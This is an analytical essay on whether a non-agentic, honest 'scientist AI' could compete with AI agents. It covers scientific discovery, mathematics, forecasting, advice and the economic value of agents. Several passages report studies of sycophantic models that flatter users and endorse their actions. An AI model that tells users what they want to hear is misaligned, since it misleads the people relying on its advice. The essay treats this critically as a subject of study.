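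Even that claim is disputed. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist objected, saying his team had told Claude about its work and that the new finding matched it. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, a Turkish account of the same New York Times story, adds that the biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied the system and related molecules for four years without publishing. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from their work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, that its biology team had no access to records of them, and that it knew of no published work describing the system.

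Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agents partly retrieved a discovery that people had already made, as Mestre suspects, or made it independently, as Anthropic says. By Mestre's account, a human team made the discovery first in either case, so the agents' main contribution was probably speed. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

Much of the search consisted of asking whether each of a very large number of genes belonged to a system that nobody had described. A scaffold could put that question to a Predictor 200,000 times and sort the answers. The agent that noticed the repeats is harder to replace, because nobody had asked about repeats. An Explainer might have suggested them, but it might also have missed them, just as it could miss the solvent theory.

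Human scientists ran all of Anthropic's experiments, as they would have done with a scientist AI, so most of the human hours (*h* in the earlier rule) are the same for an agent and a scientist AI and cancel out. A scientist AI therefore has a better chance of replacing demand for agents in biology than in fields where an agent can do everything on a computer. That could change, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out Claude operating laboratory equipment itself.

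### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics requires no laboratory work, and a computer can check a finished proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used such checks to test agents on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or helped to popularise. Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, an agent had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. The agent worked alone with mathematical software and an offline library of papers, without internet access, and had one attempt per problem, limited to 72 hours and $300.

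Five models took the test in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought Astra's total to five. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution. The main run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

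A small research institute could afford those sums. The expensive part is having a model as capable as Astra, because the other models solved none of the problems at $300 per problem. Astra solved one of the problems in all six attempts, once for only $47.

A probability could not have replaced these solutions. Two of the five, including one to a problem dating from 1931, went against what Erdős had expected. A predictor that learned mainly from mathematicians' opinions might well have favoured the wrong answer in both cases, and even a correct probability of 0.97 is not a proof. A scientist AI would have to search for the proof. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan allows for this by letting the system spend extra time generating explanations and proofs before it answers.

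So the results came from a long search towards a fixed target, with almost no action in the outside world. Elaborate agent equipment may not matter much either. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent both subagents and the library of papers, although neither had changed accuracy relative to a basic agent in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. A non-agentic system with a proof checker could perhaps match these results, but only if its mathematical ability were near the frontier.

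To be the first to solve an open problem, an AI has to keep pace with the strongest systems. A proof either passes or fails, so cheaper systems should eventually be able to solve the same problems, but by the time a modestly funded system reaches Astra's level, stronger systems may already have solved the ones Astra could. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, less than three months after the test began, and many of the solutions come from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

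Honesty also gives a scientist AI little advantage in mathematics. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten earlier results from Astra, notes that Lean removes the need to trust the model, although a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Honesty is much more valuable in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a result takes negligible resources, with biomedicine, where tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that can afford three tests a year has good reason to prefer a system whose probabilities it can trust over a more inventive but overconfident one.

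Adamczewski and Bloom add that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a whole project. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one about language models' personas and one about detecting changes in the data given to a model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days on each question, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would a conference submission.

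The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems.

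The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They started with reasonable hypotheses, close to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. After a few failed attempts to find a useful signal inside a model, one agent concluded that no such signal existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

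This mistake is easy to see from the expected information gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hypothesis starts at 50% probability, and a small test would detect the effect 30% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A negative result lowers the probability only to 42%, and the expected gain from the test is under 0.09 bits. A predictor wouldn't need to be at the frontier to get these figures roughly right and show that the agent should run a larger test before giving up.

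Good advice may not be enough, though. The agents already had AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. In the agents' self-reviews, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, which was part of the problem, and a scientist AI that quantified the faults might help with that. Kirgis and colleagues also caution that the reviewers may reject every paper, since they were never tested on a good one.

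The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own approach to the question, and co-wrote the evaluation. The agents' failures seem too basic for bias to explain them, but the evaluation covered only two projects, so its results may not carry over to other kinds of research. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of small language models, and that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of such tasks.

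For a machine-learning group, the main obstacle to replacing agents with a scientist AI is the engineering. Researchers would still have to repair the computing environments and run the hundreds of experiments themselves, however accurate the scientist AI's probabilities became. A group that could have both systems would probably use them as complements, with the scientist AI deciding which hypotheses deserve a larger test and agents running the tests.

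## The level needed for advice and forecasting

A company asking whether a contract will lead to a dispute and a minister asking what a new tax would do both want an answer. In other uses, a scientist AI is at a disadvantage because it needs more human labour. That disadvantage mostly disappears here, so the comparison with agents depends mainly on the quality of the answer. When the answer is a probability, its quality has two parts.

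A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Sharpness* is how far its forecasts separate events that will happen from those that won't. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that calibration alone isn't enough. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day will be calibrated, but the forecast won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

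### A blunt adviser and a sharp one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 supply contracts and 10 of them will end in a dispute costing $100,000. Renegotiating a contract costs $10,000 and prevents the dispute, so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a dispute is above 10%. Without advice, the company loses $1 million whether it renegotiates every contract or none. With advice, its costs are as follows:

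| Adviser | Forecasts | Contracts renegotiated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, calibrated | 40 at 22%, 60 at 2% | 40 | $520,000 |
| Sharp, calibrated | 10 at 50%, 30 at 15%, 60 at about 0.8% | 40 | $450,000 |
| Sharp, miscalibrated | 10 at 50%, 30 at 5% (really 15%), 60 at about 0.8% | 10 | $600,000 |

With the blunt adviser, the company pays $400,000 for renegotiation and expects to pay another $120,000 for 1.2 disputes among the other 60 contracts. The sharp adviser reduces those 1.2 expected disputes to 0.5. But if it reports a 5% chance of dispute for the middle group, the company leaves those 30 contracts alone and can expect 4.5 disputes from them. The blunt adviser is then worth $80,000 more than the sharp one, despite being less capable. Once the sharp adviser is calibrated, it is worth $70,000 more than the blunt one.

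A cheap but honest system could therefore beat a more capable rival, though only under fairly narrow conditions. The error is expensive here because it moves the estimate across the 10% threshold. If renegotiation cost $20,000, the company would leave the middle group alone at either 5% or 15%, and the sharp adviser would win by $700,000 to $920,000 whether or not it was miscalibrated. The error is also easy to correct, because thirty contracts at 5% should produce one or two disputes and these produce four or five. A company that keeps records will learn to read 5% as 15%. Calibration from the start is worth most when outcomes take years to arrive or when each question is unlike the last.

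Forecasting competitions can hide this kind of error. Many use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. The expected score is 0.080 for the blunt adviser and 0.071 for the miscalibrated sharp one. A leaderboard would rank the sharp adviser first, even though it costs this company more.

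The scientist AI is supposed to be calibrated by design. Bengio and colleagues define an honest Predictor as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A bad prior can still make it wrong, because matching the Bayesian posterior doesn't guarantee that events it gives a 20% chance will happen 20% of the time. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that such a system might withhold things it knows but could be trusted when it is highly confident. Bengio derives this for the case where data and compute grow without limit, so the assurance is weakest for a builder with a small budget.

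Abstaining can make up for some of this. If the sharp adviser returned "unknown" for the middle group and the company renegotiated every contract marked "unknown", the total would still be $450,000. If it returned "unknown" for all 100 contracts, the total would return to $1 million.

### How well current systems forecast

ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead in spring 2026 at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

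The human forecasts date from 2024, so people and current systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for this statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

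*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes what seems a more serious problem for advice. On questions drawn from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than they would have by repeating that price, and none had clearly beaten it. Most medical, legal and policy questions have no market price to copy, so these results are weak evidence about how well the same systems would answer them.

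Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score was

100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_professionals),

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03. On yes-or-no questions, that is the difference between giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals and giving it about 1% less. Nine of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports, although Telling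 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had cautioned in August that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

Models' calibration may be lagging behind their accuracy. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, frontier models are overconfident on prediction-market questions, and models that reason at length are more so, because deliberation raises their confidence without adding evidence. Yet Metaculus tested eight pairs of bots that differed in how much they reasoned, and in every pair the bot that reasoned more scored better. These findings could both be true if reasoning makes forecasts sharper but also too extreme. A well-calibrated scientist AI could then have an advantage, but only until developers fix the overconfidence in other models.

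General knowledge without current information helps a forecaster only a little. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search. On questions resolved after mid-2025, always forecasting the average frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer ones did no better than the older ones. The larger of two open-weight Qwen models only matched that baseline, and the smaller did worse. All six models are older than today's leading ones, and Li and colleagues expect that search would help.

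A scientist AI trained on a fixed data set would therefore need recent documents in the context of each question, which its scaffold could fetch. The top system on ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, filters what it finds, and combines forecasts from several models. As with Co-Scientist's tournament, a scaffold around a Predictor could probably do something similar. Accurate forecasting seems to require more than a single query. The best of Metaculus' own single-prompt bots came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

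### What a modest budget buys

Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament, but this gives the cheap-entry argument only limited support. The ten highest-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. They spent little because they paid to use a frontier model, and LawZero can't do that without giving up part of its safety case.

Some evidence suggests that smaller models can compete. Lightning Rod, a forecasting company, claims that its Foresight-V4 runs on a single graphics processor and performs close to superforecasters, but this is a vendor's account of its own product. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system that revises its beliefs in Bayesian steps. On 400 past questions, it scored 71.0 on an accuracy index, compared with 70.9 for the median superforecaster.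 The result suggests that explicit Bayesian reasoning need not reduce accuracy, although tests on past questions tend to overstate a system's accuracy because information about the outcome can leak into its training or search results.

A system that is somewhat behind may still be good enough. In the year to October 2025, the Brier scores of the best language models on ForecastBench improved from 0.117 to 0.102. That 0.015-point improvement is slightly larger than the 0.012-point gap between the two calibrated advisers in the contracts example. Brier scores on different sets of questions aren't strictly comparable, but a calibrated system about a year behind the frontier might be in roughly the position of the blunt adviser. It would save the company $480,000, compared with $550,000 for the sharp one. If the sharp one is available at a similar price, the company will still buy it unless it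 has another reason to prefer the scientist AI.

### Questions about policy

A policy adviser has to forecast what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

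Even a calibrated conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that hiring more police reduces the chance of a high-crime year from 80% to 70% in troubled cities and from 20% to 10% in calm ones. Cities mostly hire because they already have a problem, so suppose also that 90% of the cities that hire are troubled, compared with 10% of those that don't. The chance of a high-crime year is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64% in cities that hire and 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26% in cities that don't. Both figures are calibrated, but a mayor who read the difference between them as the effect of hiring would wrongly conclude that hiring police makes a high-crime year more likely.

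The mayor needs a causal forecast, which compares the same city with and without the extra police. The scientist AI might have an advantage because it assigns prior probabilities to causal explanations, but it would have to identify existing problems in the city that affect both police hiring and crime. A narrow system could miss that kind of factor, much as it could miss an unlisted scientific theory. The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

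Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. The outcome of a forecast about 2050 will come too late for anyone to correct the forecast, so a user has to trust the method. Honesty by design would be most valuable for these forecasts, but it would also be hardest to prove to a buyer.

### Whether users reward honesty

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that developers train today's models to please people. This training often produces sycophancy, where models tell users what they want to hear. If users like flattery, an honest adviser could lose customers even when its answers are better.

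Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model ended up about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other model. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return for similar questions.

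Participants also often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so LawZero can't count on people recognising an honest adviser. A friendlier tone might not help much either, since Cheng and colleagues found that using warm or machine-like wording made little difference to how people rated the models.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some first talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

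The two experiments made different comparisons. In the second, Conlon and Schwardmann offered an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic version, but not an unsycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and the more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely. Their suggestion that current models may already give users about as much validation as they want fits the results of both experiments. If it is right, a scientist AI would be at a disadvantage because it would offer less validation.

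Two other studies found similar results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussing their opinions rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one, but they talked to both for about the same length of time.

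Most of this evidence concerns personal conflicts and opinions, where people strongly want to be right. Someone asking whether two drugs interact has less reason to want flattery. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment wanted AI advice most for the tasks where they later found it most useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems when they were told, or could see, that the systems were more accurate. A published track record might therefore help an honest adviser more than a promise of honesty, although those experiments used fixed formats such as yes-or-no cues rather than open conversation.

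Users may also misread honest probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) improved people's decisions by adding to a calibrated model a layer based on prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make choices. A scientist AI couldn't simply copy this, because an honest Predictor is designed not to choose which number to report by its effect on the user. Separate code in the scaffold could present the number differently, but then somebody would have to decide how the user should act on it.

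### Professional buyers

Professional buyers are hurt by bad forecasts and can track accuracy, so flattery should matter less to them. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. It also reports that the British start-up Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation might develop.

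Some of these buyers also have to justify their decisions to a board, a court or a regulator. An auditor could examine the latent statements behind a scientist AI's answer. In the contracts example, a lawyer could see that the 22% forecast depended heavily on a supplier being short of cash, and could check whether it was. Existing AI forecasters also give reasons, which Hindustan Times calls useful for persuading decision-makers. But a scientist AI would compute its probability from the statements it shows, while an ordinary model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its number.

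A hospital or an insurer might accept a slightly less accurate forecast in return for this. The purchases so far are only evidence that professionals will pay for probabilities. Hedge funds, the most eager buyers, have the least reason to accept a less accurate forecast.

### Contests

Most medical questions have a sufficiency bar, meaning that a fixed level of capability is enough to answer them well. So do many legal questions, such as whether a contract is valid. Much policy analysis is similar. For example, a town deciding where to build a clinic has no opponent to outperform.

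In a contest, the value of a forecast depends on what the other side knows. Suppose an insurer offers to cover 20 of the contracts against disputes. Ten have a 50% chance of a dispute and ten have a 10% chance, but the insurer's system can't tell them apart. It gives all 20 a 30% chance, which is calibrated, and the insurer charges $30,000 for each. A rival whose system can tell them apart offers to cover the ten safer contracts for $20,000 each and takes them all. The first insurer now collects $300,000 on the other ten, pays $100,000 for each of five disputes, and loses $200,000. Its 30% forecast was calibrated across all 20 contracts but too low for the ten it still covers.

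Traders face the same problem, because the people most willing to take the other side of a bet may know more. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to Hindustan Times. His co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate such markets, after which it may be too late for ordinary investors to profit. Veselovsky sells one of those systems, but the insurer's losses show why he could be right.

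Litigation and intelligence work are also competitive. An intelligence agency that forecasts a rival's next move may gain little if the rival has forecast its response more accurately. Veselovsky worries that Russia or China may have better systems. A government with the same worry is unlikely to settle for a scientist AI that is a year behind, however honest it is.

The same question can belong to both kinds of use. An airline forecasting next year's oil price for its budget needs a reasonable estimate with well-calibrated error bars, while a trader needs a better estimate than the market's.

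Contests would be less demanding if forecasting had a ceiling that every good system could reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, which might mean that little predictable variation remained. The post still gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best humans. It notes that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, so a small improvement there may represent a lot of skill. Even if that forecast is wrong, a small edge can be worth a lot to someone who trades on it thousands of times.

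## Tasks that users want carried out

A shop owner has to move her website to a new server. A scientist AI could tell her how likely each method is to lose orders during the move, but she would still have to do the work herself. She would probably prefer to delegate the move to a system that can carry it out as well as advise on it. A scientist AI starts at a disadvantage on such tasks because the hours of work left to the user can outweigh the benefit of a better answer.

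In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern compares agents with "tool AIs", which only work out answers for people to act on. Gwern argues that agents are worth more economically because they act without waiting for people, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments. If only the economic claim is right, a scientist AI could be as intelligent as any agent and still lose these tasks to agents. If both claims are right, it would also be less intelligent.

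### Acting without waiting for people

The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a person takes a share *f* of the total time and an AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

times as fast. However large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/*f*. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in an automated trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

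Suppose the shop owner's move takes ten hours, six to plan and four to carry out. An adviser that planned instantly would make the job 2.5 times as fast. A more intelligent adviser wouldn't speed it up further unless its plans took less work to carry out. An agent that needed only ten minutes of her time could make the job up to 60 times as fast. The value of this speed depends on the task, and is higher for a trader who may pay a large sum to save a millisecond than for someone choosing a pension, who can wait a few days.

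Gwern adds that people who stay involved may stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and their choices still helped them win. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

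Chess is an unusually good case for the claim, because the rules never change and nobody disputes the result. Gwern's example from aviation is harder to interpret. Human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and Gwern doubts that a human pilot makes flying safer on balance, but accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. Airlines still employ pilots, partly because regulators require it and partly because a rare emergency could kill hundreds of people.

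Like Shahidi and colleagues, Gwern argues that people want results. They use Google Maps to get to their destination, and would rather not drive. Gwern expects users to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, and the history of Google Maps fits this fairly well. Drivers have followed its directions for about two decades, but for most of that time no machine could do the driving. If this is typical, a scientist AI could remain in demand for such tasks only while agents do them badly or the law forbids agents from doing them.

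An honest adviser might even recommend AI agents to its users. If the shop owner asks for the cheapest reliable way to move her site, the correct answer may be to use one. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, makes the related argument that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the most effective resources available, which include the AI itself.

### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

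Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool AI where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also assumes that extra options are harmless, whereas the case for a scientist AI is that some are dangerous.

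The more substantial argument is that learning involves choices at many levels, and a system that makes them well learns better. The first two columns of the table below follow Gwern's list. The last column applies the scientist AI's training rule, which scores the AI only on how well it fits a fixed data set.

| Where the choice arises | Example | Open to a scientist AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one computation | Concentrating on the relevant part of the input, or working longer on hard questions | Yes |
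| During training | Deciding which examples to study most | Yes, if fit to the data is the only measure |
| In the system's design | Searching for a better network architecture | Yes, if fit to the data is the only measure |
| In collecting data | Asking for the most informative new measurement | Yes, if a person decides whether to collect it |
| In the outside world | Learning from the results of its own actions | No |

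Most of the evidence in Gwern's essay concerns the first three levels. Attention, for example, lets a network concentrate on part of its input, and nearly all language models now use it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a scientist AI can use whatever architecture works best, so it would benefit from attention too. Calling attention an "action" is reasonable for Gwern's purposes, but attention doesn't give a system goals in the world.

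Using earlier results to choose each new test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a laboratory knows that a compound becomes toxic somewhere between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and wants to find the point to within one milligram. It needs about 1,000 tests if it fixes them all in advance, but only ten if it starts at 500 and halves the remaining range after each result. A scientist AI could recommend each dose for a technician to test, so the laboratory doesn't need an agent to get this saving. An agent would only remove the wait between tests, which makes a big difference if each test is a millisecond of simulation, but almost none if each takes a week.

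Gwern's case is strongest on learning from one's own actions. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, explored positions that never appear in human games, and became superhuman. Gwern also describes a robot arm learning to grip. A data set of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the data would have nothing to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve.

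### What prediction contributes

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict static data. He described GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift" with a light adapter on top. The forklift was a next-word predictor that had taken 99.9% of the computing power, and the adapter turned it into a useful chatbot. A model can take trillions of training steps on existing text, but not if each step requires it to act and wait for the outcome.

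Barak didn't claim that people could get the same economic benefits without agents, so his reply doesn't rebut Gwern's economic claim. His 99.9% is also a share of computing power, not ability. A final stage of training that uses little computing power could still make a very large difference to what a model can do.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, has since provided a test. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised a base model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. According to figures DeepSeek published later, this took about 4% of the computing time spent on the base model.

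Both sides can cite this as support. The jump in accuracy was large, and predicting text hadn't produced it. But reinforcement learning needs a good predictor to start from, because a model earns no reward until it solves a problem. Gwern agrees that it is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Barak's figure is also out of date, because xAI announced in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale".

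DeepSeek's model earned rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems, not for acting in the outside world. So the result shows that practice helps, but not that a system has to act on the world to become intelligent. A scientist AI could presumably get some of the same benefit if its developers added computer-checked solutions to the data for its next training run.

Replying in the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio distinguished between making the best prediction from the available information and deciding which experiments would provide more. He said a predictor can learn to do the first from records of what an agent did, what it observed and what followed. These records can come from any agent, not just the system being trained. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a predictor can forecast agents' actions and their consequences without becoming an agent.

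A predictor can learn what a drug does from the record of a randomised trial, even if it didn't run the trial itself. This answers *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, which shares Duraisamy's concern about learning what causes what, and concludes that a system that can't explore will always be behind.

The reply works less well for practical skills. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a year or two earlier, AI models were extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and that developers needed a lot of extra training to fix this. Gwern observes that experts avoid stupid mistakes, so recordings of them rarely show how to recover from one. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of leading somewhere the recordings don't cover, the chance of getting through 100 steps without this happening is only 37%. An agent that practises will make those mistakes and learn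 to recover from them.

Recordings from agents that practise would include the mistakes too, but somebody would have to build and run those agents. Bengio also said that the predictor would currently need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from new observations, so it would tend to lag behind a system that learns as it works. He expects the predictor to benefit from other developers' research on that problem.

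The intelligence claim seems weak for knowledge of the world and much stronger for skills that people and machines learn by doing. Those skills matter most in the tasks that people want to delegate, which makes it harder for a scientist AI to replace agents.

### A growth model with and without agents

How much could agents be worth to an economy? Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, built a model for the research organisation RAND that compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people. In Agent World, AI can replace them. Output *Y* in the two worlds is

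Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − α)

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1 − α)

*K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents at work, and ω is how many people's work each does. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35.

The term ω*N* sets off a loop in Agent World:

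1. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year.
2. Each unit of hardware runs a certain number of agents.
3. Some agents produce goods and services, and others do research.
4. Research raises *A*, although new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows.
5. Output rises, which pays for more hardware.

In Tool World, the hardware runs no independent agents. AI makes each human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive, and the number of workers grows only as fast as the population.

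Many of these quantities are guesses, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain ones at random from wide ranges. The results were as follows:

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

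Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, though Sytsma also writes "three times" and "nearly four times" in summaries. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average a lot. An economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years becomes only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster by around 0.1 points a year because agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce.

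Agent World usually wins, which Sytsma notes is unsurprising because the model ties Tool World to human population growth and frees Agent World from it. The size of the gap depended most on how many agents a unit of hardware can run. The share of output spent on hardware also mattered a lot, while the amount of ordinary work that each agent does, ω, mattered much less. In this model, agents are valuable mainly because an economy can keep buying more of them, an advantage that no adviser can offer, however intelligent it is.

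When agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World, but when they made up 90% or more, the gap exceeded 25 percentage points a year by 2045. If that is right, a country gains little by using a few agents for research and has a strong incentive to hand nearly all of it to them.

These figures are close to an upper bound, because Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that the transition causes no disruption, and that agents are perfect substitutes for human workers. If agents and people need each other, the number of people would limit Agent World too. Sytsma also calculates that, for a government to prefer Tool World until 2045, safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP, depending on the government's attitude to risk. He considers this a relatively modest price for avoiding a catastrophe.

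A general scientist AI fits neither world. Unlike agents, it wouldn't add workers, but it would be broader than the specialised systems in Tool World, which can't double a researcher's productivity. In the model, technology advances in proportion to research effort, so an adviser that made researchers ten times as productive would make technology advance about ten times as fast at first. A tenfold gain may not be achievable if people still have to run the experiments. Tool World also leaves out the direct help a general scientist AI could give an accountant or a nurse, because its tools only speed up research. The 3.8-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of what a country would lose by choosing a general scientist AI over agents.

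### What people ask AI to do

Usage data show demand more directly. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into three kinds: *asking*, where the user wants information or advice; *doing*, where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task; and *expressing*, where the user wants neither. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of OpenAI's research up to mid-2025, reports that 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. Among messages about work, 56% were doing.

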